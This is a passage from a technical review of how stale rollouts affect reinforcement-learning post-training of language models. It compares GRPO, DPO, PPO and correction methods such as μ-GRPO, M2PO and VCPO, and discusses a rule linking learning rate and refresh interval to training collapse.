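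The theory is least useful for explaining why training breaks down. It assumes that every round finds the minimum of a well-behaved loss, so it can't predict the sudden divergence or the collapse to very short answers that Lanchantin and colleagues saw. It also doesn't explain why $s = 100$ worked for math but was unstable for chat. In the DPO theorem, an outdated sampler only makes the data less informative. In GRPO, old rollouts also bias the updates through clipping, according to a bound derived in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

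## Which training losses tolerate old samples?

The loss partly determines how long a run can go between refreshes, because some losses tolerate old rollouts much better than others. In an early comparison, *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and varied how many batches the model generated at a time.

### Four losses on older and older samples

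In the basic setup, the policy and its reward model each had 410 million parameters. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. It labeled the data used to train the small reward model, and its scores later determined how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones. A policy that merely exploited the small model's errors would therefore gain little in the final test.

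Each run made 256 updates, with 512 samples per update. The policy generated $N$ batches, trained on them one after another, and then generated the next $N$, so $N$ is the synchronization interval $s$. At $N = 64$, the policy generated new responses only four times per run.

PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, though $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against the policy's distance from the starting model, the runs for all values of $N$ followed roughly the same curve. Old samples therefore slowed PPO's progress along the curve without worsening the tradeoff between quality and drift.

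The losses differed most at larger intervals. PPO performed best with fresh samples but lost much of its performance as the samples got older. RLOO is a simpler policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, needs no second network to predict rewards. It also lost much of its performance, even though Noukhovitch and colleagues had modified it to handle old samples better. Online DPO kept far more of its performance up to $N = 16$, and it was the only one of the three to learn a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

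DPO used two responses per prompt while the other two methods used one, which may have helped it tolerate old samples. To check this, Noukhovitch and colleagues added a fourth method that also samples two responses but fine-tunes the policy only on the better one. It lost performance with old samples too, so the second response alone doesn't explain DPO's robustness. They suggest that the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response does. DPO also needs no correction for the age of a sample, and its loss gives a pair less weight as the policy learns it.

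Larger policies tolerated old samples better. With online DPO and a 410-million-parameter policy, the runs at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the worst run, at $N = 64$, ended close to it. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect.

These results come from one task with short responses and from models much smaller than those in most later studies. The comparison also leaves out GRPO, which most later work on math uses. Long math solutions are a harder test for any loss that relies on importance ratios, because small changes in each token's probability add up over thousands of tokens.

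### How old samples break GRPO

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates between refreshes. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens moved outside the range and stopped contributing, and accuracy leveled off early. When they widened the range to 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first, so the old rollouts still contained useful information, but it collapsed partway through training.

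The problem came from bad responses, meaning those that scored below their group's average. Importance ratios are always positive, so a lower limit of 0 never takes effect, and every token of a bad response keeps its gradient. Each update uses new rollouts, but the same frozen model generated them all, so the same kinds of mistakes keep appearing. Training continues to lower their probability long after the policy has stopped making them. The average ratio on bad responses fell sharply before runs collapsed, but stayed close to 1 in stable runs.

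Suppose a wrong answer has three tokens, and training has made the first token very unlikely but hardly changed the probabilities of the other two.

| Token | Probability, behavior policy | Probability, current policy | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

The behavior policy began one response in five with this first token, but the current policy would do so only once in 100,000 tries. GRPO gives the second and third tokens weights of 0.9 and 1.1, as if the current policy still often reached them. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all three tokens and give each token a weight of about 0.00005, so GRPO's weights on the last two tokens are about 20,000 times too large.

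Clipping doesn't catch this because it checks each token separately, and even the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would leave both tokens active. Clipping to this range helps earlier, by removing the first token's gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8, but it also discards much of the useful signal.

The quantity that GRPO leaves out is the relative chance of reaching a token at all:

$$R_{t-1} = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1} \rho_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

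Tian and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting mismatch. Suppose that a share $m$ of the training tokens follow such abandoned openings, and that the current policy reaches these tokens at most $r$ times as often as the behavior policy did. They measure the chi-square divergence between the training tokens and those that would appear if the current policy wrote the openings. This divergence is 0 when the two have the same distribution, and here it is at least $m(1-r)^2/r$. If 1% of tokens are affected, the bound is 0.005 at $r = 0.5$ but 200 at $r = 0.00005$.

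The exact correction, which multiplies the token ratios together, is very noisy for long responses. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.005, the product is about 147. If every ratio is 0.995, the product is about 0.007. The first response then counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, although no token's probability has changed by more than half a percent. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* bounds the error from using separate token ratios instead of the product. The bound grows in proportion to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of $|\log \rho_t|$ over the response. In both examples $D$ is about 5, so this factor is also about 147. Methods for old samples therefore use a biased correction, a very noisy one, or a compromise between the two.

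### Dropping responses that the policy has abandoned

To find out which updates caused the damage, Tian and colleagues removed different parts of the bad responses and trained again. They marked a token in a bad response as a *trigger* if its ratio had fallen below 0.0001, so the first token in the example would be a trigger. All runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the wide clipping range.

| What they removed from bad responses | Result |
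|---|---|
| Nothing | collapse |
| Only the trigger tokens | collapse |
| The other tokens after the first trigger | stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | stable |
| The whole response, if it contained a trigger | stable |

The second and third rows show that removing the near-impossible tokens did not help, but removing the ordinary-looking tokens after them did. The near-impossible tokens already had almost no weight because their ratios were tiny. The results match the example, in which the second and third tokens cause the problem.

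μ-GRPO, the method built on this result, combines the wide clipping range with a rule for dropping bad responses. If any token in a bad response has a ratio below 0.0001, the trainer ignores the whole response for that update. It never drops good responses this way. Removing only the later tokens would also work, and the three stable options reached similar average accuracies in full runs, from 47.6% to 48.0%.

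Averaged over training, the rule removed only 0.2% to 4.0% of tokens across five models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it removed 15% before the first refresh and less than 0.4% in every later stage, so most of the removal happened while the policy was first moving away from its starting point.

Both settings matter, but neither needs precise tuning. On the same model, accuracy was 48.0% with a threshold of 0.0001, 47.6% with 0.000001, and 45.2% with 0.1, which discarded too many useful responses. Raising the upper clipping limit from 5 to 10 made almost no difference, but removing it lowered accuracy to 43.6%. The limit on good responses is therefore still needed alongside the rule for bad ones.

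### Accuracy on five models

In the main comparison, every run made 4,096 updates with 32 problems per update. Standard GRPO generated new rollouts every 4 updates. The other methods, including M2PO, an earlier method for handling old samples, did so every 1,024 updates, so their runs had four stages of generation and training. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of math problems. "DeepSeek-7B" is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

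| Model | GRPO, every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | M2PO, every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, every 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| *Average* | 43.2 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 43.5 |

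Plain GRPO lost 4 to 9 points on every model when refreshes became rare. Both remedies recovered nearly all of those points on average. μ-GRPO matched or slightly beat standard GRPO on four models but fell about 2 points short on Qwen3-8B, where M2PO did better. Qwen3-8B is also the only model on which μ-GRPO removed more tokens in the last stage (4.7%) than in the first (3.8%). Perhaps the policy kept drifting too far between refreshes there, but the experiments don't test this.

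Small differences in the table mean little. Tian and colleagues evaluated each run every 200 updates and reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. This inflates all the scores somewhat and hides any decline late in training. The gains of 0.2 to 0.7 points on three of the models are well within the variation expected between two runs with the same settings.

Part of the gain may also come from the wider clipping range. With the μ-GRPO rule and a refresh every 4 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 47.7%, compared with 47.3% for standard GRPO. The run with rare refreshes scored only 0.3 points higher than that μ-GRPO run.

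They then kept the number of updates at 4,096 and changed how many stages the run had:

| Updates between refreshes | Stages | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 47.7 |
| 512 | 8 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 48.0 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 46.1 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 45.7 |

The single-stage run is offline training, since the starting model wrote every response. It is a cleaner test than the offline chat run in the Llama sweep because it had as many rollouts as the other runs, so its deficit of only 2 points can't come from having fewer responses. Offline μ-GRPO even beat four-stage plain GRPO, which scored 41.8%, so how the loss handled old samples mattered more here than refreshing them.

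A further experiment used one fixed set of rollouts, with eight responses to each training problem, and varied only the batch size. With 32 problems per update, the policy made 1,259 updates and reached 44.2%. With 256 problems, it made 157 updates and reached 41.9%. The benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from the added staleness.

The only test outside math is on programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started at 8.2% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark and reached 39.3% with standard GRPO and 38.6% with μ-GRPO. The math and programming tasks all have answers that a program can check, so the results don't show how μ-GRPO would do with a reward model and open-ended chat.

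### Other ways to limit the damage

M2PO comes from Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*. Their title describes the pattern in the run with the wide clipping range, which learned well before it collapsed. Where GRPO limits each token's ratio, M2PO limits how far the whole batch has drifted. Documentation by Ma (2025), *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO)*, gives the measure, for a batch of $n$ tokens, as

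$$\hat M_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\log \rho_i)^2$$

The trainer removes tokens with extreme ratios until this average is below a limit. Tian and colleagues used the recommended limit of 0.04. If every token in a batch has a ratio of 1.22, the average is just under 0.04 and M2PO keeps them all, whereas GRPO would discard every token that belongs to a good response. But a single token with a ratio of 0.00005 adds 98 to the sum being averaged, which is enough to put a batch of 1,000 tokens over the limit.

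*Prosperity before Collapse* reports that M2PO clips far fewer tokens than GRPO on old data and stays stable with rollouts at least 256 updates old. In tests on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, its accuracy matched that of on-policy training. Removing individual tokens did not prevent collapse in the masking experiment, but M2PO probably succeeds because it can restrain the policy much earlier, long before any token becomes nearly impossible. A token with a ratio of 0.5 already contributes 0.48, twelve times the limit.

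In preliminary experiments for *BAPO* (2025), GRPO clipped more tokens as rollouts got older. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, also fell faster, so the policy explored less. To counter this, BAPO adapts the clipping limits during training so that neither good nor bad responses dominate the updates.

VCPO, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, starts from the exact correction and tries to control its noise. It gives each response the product of its token ratios as a weight $w_i$, capped at 8. To judge how reliable a batch of $B$ responses is, it computes the *effective sample size* from the uncapped weights:

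$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_B)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_B^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is $B$. If seven of eight responses have weight 0.1 and the other has weight 8, it is about 1.2, so the batch is hardly more informative than one response. VCPO computes the effective sample size as a share of the batch, divides it by the same share in on-policy training, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. If the on-policy share is 1, the learning rate in this example drops to 38% of normal.

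VCPO also changes the baseline, the number that it subtracts from each reward to decide whether a response was good or bad. GRPO uses the group's average. VCPO uses a weighted average that minimizes the noise in the update:

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|g_i\|^2\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \|g_i\|^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. So the responses that would change the policy most have the most influence on the baseline.

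Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math with samples up to 12 updates old. VCPO stayed stable and matched training on fresh samples, while training with most other remedies collapsed. With Qwen2.5-7B and samples up to 10 updates old, VCPO scored 71.6% on Math500, against 72.0% for fresh samples, and it remained stable at a lag of 128 updates. Training was more fragile on long tasks. When the model had to call tools over several turns, a run that only capped the weights collapsed with samples 2 updates old, while VCPO scored 27.8% on a competition exam, against 26.7% for fresh samples.

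*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) addresses the gap in GRPO by including the tokens before the current one in the correction. Its method, MinPRO, beat M2PO by an average of 1.4 points with Qwen3-8B-Base in the comparison's most off-policy setting.

Another approach leaves the current policy out of the weight. For language models that generate text by diffusion instead of word by word, *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) weights each response by its probability under an ideal target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. Neither probability changes during training, so the weight can't drift. Training stayed stable for 24 updates on the same batch. DPO avoids this drift too, but none of these studies compares its method with DPO, so it's unclear whether DPO still tolerates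 old samples better than a corrected form of GRPO.

### Almost no loss, or a loss with every algorithm?

The results of two studies of the same model seem to conflict for much smaller amounts of staleness. In *Part II: ROLL Flash*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an Alibaba training system that generates and trains at the same time. Its *async ratio* is the maximum number of updates a rollout may lag behind the policy. With Qwen3-8B-Base, they found almost no loss of accuracy at ratios of 2 and 8, both with GRPO and with several methods designed for old samples. These runs scored slightly higher than synchronous training on two math benchmarks and slightly lower on a third.

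*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, from July 2026, concludes that staleness harms every algorithm. It compares GRPO with two variants. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and drops prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. GSPO uses one ratio for a whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. The paper also adds its own correction, SIS, to each algorithm. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks after 1,600 updates, for different numbers of updates per batch of rollouts.

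| Loss | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates | Change from 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.1 | 49.1 | 48.6 | −0.5 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 51.5 | 48.8 | −2.4 |
| GSPO | 52.4 | 50.1 | 49.0 | −3.4 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.6 | 51.6 | 51.9 | −0.7 |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.1 | 53.4 | 52.9 | −2.2 |
| GSPO with SIS | 53.5 | 52.2 | 50.2 | −3.4 |

The results are more mixed than the conclusion. GRPO dropped only half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance, and neither GRPO nor DAPO got worse between 4 and 8 updates. The clear drops were for DAPO at 16 updates and GSPO throughout.

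The two studies also cover different ranges. The oldest rollouts reach a staleness of 15 with 16 updates per batch but only 7 with 8 updates, close to the limit of 8 in the Alibaba runs. At that level, both studies find little or no loss with GRPO. They differ in other respects as well:

| | Lu and colleagues | *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest staleness tested | 8 updates | 15 updates |
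| Baseline | synchronous training | 4 updates per batch |
| Prompts per update | 32 | 256 |
| Longest response | about 31,000 tokens | about 3,000 tokens |
| Point of comparison | synchronous run at 400 steps | all runs at 1,600 updates |
| Benchmarks include | Math500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math | Math500, AMC23, AIME 2024 and 2025 |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. On Math500, which both used, GRPO's score rose from 80.4% to 83.0% when the number of updates went from 4 to 16, and DAPO's barely changed. Most of DAPO's decline came from AMC23, where it dropped from 81.9% to 73.8%, or about three of the test's 40 problems. AMC23 also accounts for about half of GSPO's decline. But GSPO fell by 3.6 points on Math500 too, so the evidence that it is sensitive to stale samples doesn't come only from AMC23.

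The longer runs may also have given damage more time to build up. Longer responses should make old samples harder to correct, so response length can't explain why the Alibaba runs did better. Lu and colleagues conclude from smoothed curves that the differences are minimal, but this comparison could miss a loss of a point or two. Together, the studies suggest that GRPO tolerates a lag of about eight updates well, at least on this model and at the learning rate both used, $10^{-6}$.

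In the July study, the choice of loss had a larger effect than staleness. With 4 updates per batch, accuracy ranged from 47.3% with no correction to 55.1% for DAPO with SIS. This gap of almost 8 points was more than twice the largest drop in accuracy from using older rollouts. Even with 16 updates per batch, DAPO with SIS beat plain GRPO with 4.

SIS accepts each token at random with probability $\rho_t/M_t$, where $M_t$ is the largest ratio among the likely alternatives at that position. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio. The paper proves that accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution, but the overall correction is not exact because the rejected tokens no longer follow the behavior policy's distribution. Suppose the behavior policy chose between two tokens with equal probability, and the current policy prefers the first by 75% to 25%.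 SIS gives them 60% and 40% of the total weight on average. It pulls the weights partway back toward those of uncorrected training, which reduces noise but adds some bias. SIS still improved all nine averages in the study.

### When the test setup decides the winner

Papers can also disagree because runs with the same label use different losses. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) found several such problems after a new method, SAN, had repeatedly beaten its competitors. SAN reduces the weight of tokens that are unusually improbable under the current policy and doesn't use the behavior policy's probabilities. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school math problems.

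One competitor was GRPO with ordinary clipping. The training software can compute the denominator of the importance ratio from the probabilities recorded when the behavior policy generated the samples, or recompute it with the current policy just before the update. Pan had chosen to recompute it. With one update per batch, this made the numerator and denominator identical, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. By the end of an interval of 96 updates, the sampled tokens had become on average more than 1,000 times less likely under the current policy, but the logged number of clipped tokens was still zero.

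| Loss | Accuracy, refresh every 64 updates | Accuracy, refresh every 96 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without any working correction | 74–78% | 10–28% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 76–81% | 76–79% |

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its recorded probability, up to a maximum of 2. The runs lasted 100 updates, so they were almost entirely offline at an interval of 96, yet this correction kept them stable. Training at that interval failed without the correction, but at an interval of 64 the correction made little difference, so a study's conclusion about it would depend on the interval tested. Once the comparison was repaired, SAN no longer had an advantage in this setup.

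A second setup had a different fault. It trained on rollouts up to 32 updates old, but used the first batch for 33 updates in a row while its queue was filling. Truncated importance sampling failed completely in all four runs. When Pan gave every update a new batch and kept the same schedule of ages, the method reached 67–68%. SAN did about equally well with either queue and kept a lead of 7 to 10 points here. Because the ages were the same in both versions, the repeated batch caused the failure, so a loss that handles old samples well can still fail when the same ones are reused many times.

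## How long can the interval be before training collapses?

In *Probe the Harness*, GRPO without a working correction trained reasonably well with 64 updates between refreshes and failed with 96, whereas μ-GRPO trained well with 1,024. The loss explains part of that spread, but the learning rate, $\eta$, also affects how far the policy moves between refreshes. Adam changes a typical parameter by roughly $\eta$ at most per update, so the interval times the learning rate, $S\eta$, roughly limits how far a parameter can move between refreshes.

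### A boundary and a clock

Song and colleagues varied both factors. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using ordinary GRPO with no extra remedy for old samples. Each update used eight responses to each of 256 problems, and the learning rate stayed constant within a run. They counted a run as collapsed if its average training reward fell abruptly and severely. The table gives $S\eta$ in millionths for each combination. Both models had the same outcomes.

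| Learning rate $\eta$ | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ | Recorded time of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 8.0, collapse | 16, collapse | 32, collapse | 32 updates |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.0, collapse | 8.0, collapse | 16, collapse | 64 updates |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.6, stable | 3.2, collapse | 6.4, collapse | 160 updates |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.8, stable | 1.6, stable | 3.2, collapse | 320 updates |

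Training was stable in every run where the interval times the learning rate was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, and it collapsed in every run where that product was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate.

The product determines whether a run collapses, but the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. Collapse always came after $3.2 \times 10^{-5}/\eta$ updates, whatever the interval, so the learning rates of all updates before it added up to the same total. Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. At $S = 32$, cutting $\eta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a developer who stopped at update 200 would have thought the run was healthy.

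To check that stable runs were not just slow to collapse, Song and colleagues trained the 3B model four times at $S = 32$, for about 1,400 updates each, with learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $8 \times 10^{-8}$. All four runs lasted more than twice as long as an unstable run would be expected to last, and their accuracy on held-out problems settled near 50%. At the highest learning rate, the product of learning rate and $S$ was $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$, which narrows the stability boundary for this model to between $2.56 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

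Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of math problems at $S = 16$, was stable at $\eta = 10^{-7}$ for about 800 updates and collapsed at the three higher rates after 64, 128 and 320 updates. The boundary between stable and unstable learning rates therefore falls in the same range as for Llama, but the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse is $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the Llama value. These runs support the link between learning rate and collapse time, but because they test only one interval, they can't show that the interval has no effect on collapse time.

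The collapse times agree less closely than they appear to. A frozen copy of the model generates the responses between refreshes, so a collapse shows up in the training reward only after the next refresh. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the policy could have failed between updates 24 and 32 with $S = 8$, between 16 and 32 with $S = 16$, and at any point in the first 32 updates with $S = 32$. With these learning rates, every predicted collapse also happens to fall at a multiple of 32, where all three intervals have a refresh. The evidence is better at $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-7}$, where the policy failed between updates 144 and 160 with $S = 16$ and between 128 and 160 with $S = 32$.

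Song and colleagues ran most settings once, but they repeated the 3B runs at $S = 32$ with three random seeds. At each learning rate, all three runs collapsed at the same refresh. The results are therefore reproducible in this setup, though the grid has only three intervals, all within a factor of four of each other.

### Why the bias grows and then resets

The theory behind the product rule starts from the error that old samples introduce into an update. Let $\theta$ be the current policy's parameters and $\phi$ the behavior policy's. Let $\mathcal{H}(\theta,\phi)$ be the average GRPO gradient at $\theta$ when the behavior policy writes the samples. The bias is the difference from the gradient with fresh samples:

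$$\delta = \mathcal{H}(\theta,\phi) - \mathcal{H}(\theta,\theta)$$

The behavior policy affects this gradient through the importance ratios and through the choice of responses. Song and colleagues bound these effects separately.

1. Keep the old responses and change only the importance ratios. If the gradient varies smoothly with the ratios, this changes it by at most $L\,\|\theta-\phi\|$ for some constant $L$.
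2. Keep the loss and replace the old responses with fresh ones. If no gradient is longer than $\Gamma$, the change is at most $\Gamma\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of old and fresh responses. This step uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much any average can differ between two distributions.
3. For nearby policies, assume that $D$ is at most $C\,\|\theta-\phi\|^2$. The second change is then at most $\Gamma\sqrt{2C}\,\|\theta-\phi\|$.
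4. After $k$ updates since the refresh, each moving the parameters by at most $\eta U$, the distance $\|\theta-\phi\|$ is at most $k\eta U$.

Adding the two changes gives

$$\|\delta\| \le \big(L + \Gamma\sqrt{2C}\big)\,U\,k\,\eta$$

With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-7}$, the factor $k\eta$ starts at 0, rises to $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ at the last update of the cycle, and returns to 0 at the refresh. With $S = 8$ and $\eta = 4 \times 10^{-7}$, it rises four times as fast over a cycle a quarter as long, so it peaks at nearly the same value, $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$.

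This is only an upper limit, so the actual bias could be much smaller, and it need not grow steadily within a cycle. The bound also doesn't give the bias's direction, and a bias that pulls the policy back toward the behavior policy would be harmless or even helpful. Song and colleagues found that GRPO can produce bias in either direction. When they isolated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation in a very large group of responses, it pushed the policy further along its path on problems that the model solves less than half the time and pulled it back on easier ones. This effect disappeared in groups of two or three.

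The bound also does not explain a collapse at the tenth refresh, since it returns to zero at each of the nine earlier ones. To explain such a collapse, Song and colleagues add a model with stronger assumptions. It assumes that the bias reinforces the policy's recent movement, that the direction of movement survives each refresh, and that Adam limits the speed. The policy then moves a fixed distance per unit of learning rate until it leaves the region where the GRPO loss is reliable, which would explain the timing of the collapse. Song and colleagues did not test these assumptions, though they list measurements that could.

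### What a longer interval costs in learning

Suppose a developer applies the rule with the cautious limit $S\eta = 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The sum of the learning rates over a run roughly bounds how far the policy can move.

| Interval $S$ | Highest learning rate | Total over 1,000 updates | Updates needed for a total of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1,000 |
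| 32 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4,000 |
| 128 | $1.25 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16,000 |

In 1,000 updates, a run at $S = 128$ can move the policy only a sixteenth as far as a run at $S = 8$. Each row takes 125 cycles to reach the same total. If the rule held exactly, longer intervals would not reduce the number of refreshes needed to move the policy a given distance, but would add updates, each of which needs its own rollouts.

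This calculation is pessimistic, and the row for $S = 128$ lies far outside the tested range. A smaller total doesn't always mean less learning, because at a high learning rate many steps cancel out. The 3B run at $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ learned well in 1,400 updates, with a total of only $7 \times 10^{-5}$.

The same reasoning applies when the learning rate falls during training. If the rate halves, the model takes twice as many updates to move the same distance, so a fixed interval becomes more conservative.

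### How far the rule reaches

The numerical boundary does not apply to DPO. In the math runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online DPO trained stably at $s = 100$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$. The product of $s$ and $\eta$, $10^{-4}$, is about 30 times the lowest product at which GRPO collapsed. The loss and the model were different. The DPO runs also used a larger Adam $\epsilon$, which shrank the steps of parameters with small gradients, so the product overstates how far the policy moved.

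Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs are a fairer comparison because they kept the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. DPO did well over 1,500 updates at $s = 10$, three times the GRPO boundary, but was too unstable to use at $s = 100$. If a similar boundary exists for that recipe, it lies where the product of the learning rate and the interval is between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. But they used only one learning rate, so their results can't show whether that product matters or only the interval. No study has yet mapped the boundary for DPO as Song and colleagues did for GRPO.

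Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, provides a better test, using GRPO with truncated importance sampling to correct for old samples. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school math. At a learning rate of $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, runs with a refresh every 96 updates were stable. With a refresh every 192, all three seeds reached about 80% accuracy and then collapsed at update 190, just before the first refresh. Lowering the learning rate to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $10^{-6}$ prevented the collapse, as a product rule predicts, but final accuracy was only 82% and 79%, respectively, compared with 86% at the shorter interval.

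| Training | $S$ | $\eta$ | $S\eta$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, math | 16 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | collapse |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 10 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | good results |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 100 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | too unstable |
| DPO, Llama 3.1 8B, math | 100 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | stable |
| Corrected GRPO, Qwen 1.5B, grade-school math | 96 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | stable |
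| Corrected GRPO, Qwen 1.5B, grade-school math | 192 | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | stable |
| Corrected GRPO, Qwen 1.5B, grade-school math | 192 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | collapse |
| Corrected GRPO, Qwen 1.5B, competition math | 192 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-4}$ | stable |

The rule has the same form here, but the boundary is about a hundred times higher than in the Llama sweep. The boundary also depends on the task. On competition problems, the same model learned more slowly, its policy drifted less, and training did not collapse at a product that made it collapse on easier problems.

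Even for one model and task, the product doesn't fully determine when training collapses. Pan also sampled from the behavior policy at temperature 0.8, which favors likely tokens, while keeping the policy being trained at temperature 1. With this change, all three seeds remained stable at an interval of 192 and matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling at an interval of 96. The probabilities of likely tokens change more slowly during training, so the samples stay usable for longer. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 was no better than 0.8, and no temperature prevented a collapse at an interval of 288.

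Ordinary GRPO can also remain stable well past the boundary. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, it leveled off at a lower accuracy instead of collapsing when refreshes were 1,024 updates apart. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, also appears in the Llama sweep. At that interval, the rule would require a learning rate below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, hundreds of times lower than the usual $10^{-6}$. The Llama score comes from the run's best checkpoint, so accuracy could have declined later, but the accuracy curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows a plateau.

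Results conflict most sharply for Qwen3-8B. Song and colleagues recorded a collapse after 64 updates at $S = 16$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* used the base version of that model with the same interval, learning rate and number of prompts per update. In that setup, GRPO completed 1,600 updates, and its accuracy was only half a point lower than with an interval of 4.

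Clipping might explain some of this. In Pan's runs, which made one update per batch, clipping was inactive because of how the training software, verl, computed the importance ratios. Song and colleagues also used verl and made one update per batch, but they describe ratios measured against the behavior policy, so it is unclear whether their clipping was inactive. A log of clipped tokens could settle this. Clipping would still not explain everything, because Pan's run without a correction, at a product 40 times past the Llama boundary, first faltered at update 120, when its learning rates added up to 7.5 times the Llama clock.

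Developers can therefore rely on the general rule of lowering the learning rate when they lengthen the interval, but they have to find the point where training collapses for each setup. Song and colleagues recommend running a coarse sweep, then testing the chosen setting over the full length of the planned run.

### Refreshing by measured drift

A more direct approach is to measure how far the policy has moved and refresh when it has gone too far. *Adaptive Policy Synchronization for Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for programs that collect experience in parallel. Each program fetches new parameters only when the KL divergence between its policy and the current one exceeds a threshold. The experiments used PPO on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, so they provide little evidence about language models.

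*AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts a different kind of interval. In language-model training across many machines, copies of the model train separately and synchronize by periodically combining their parameters. The method measures how far the copies have drifted and divides by the sum of the learning rates since the last synchronization, because equal numbers of steps can represent different amounts of training. The same reasoning applies to the GRPO boundary, though *AutoLoCo* involves no rollouts.

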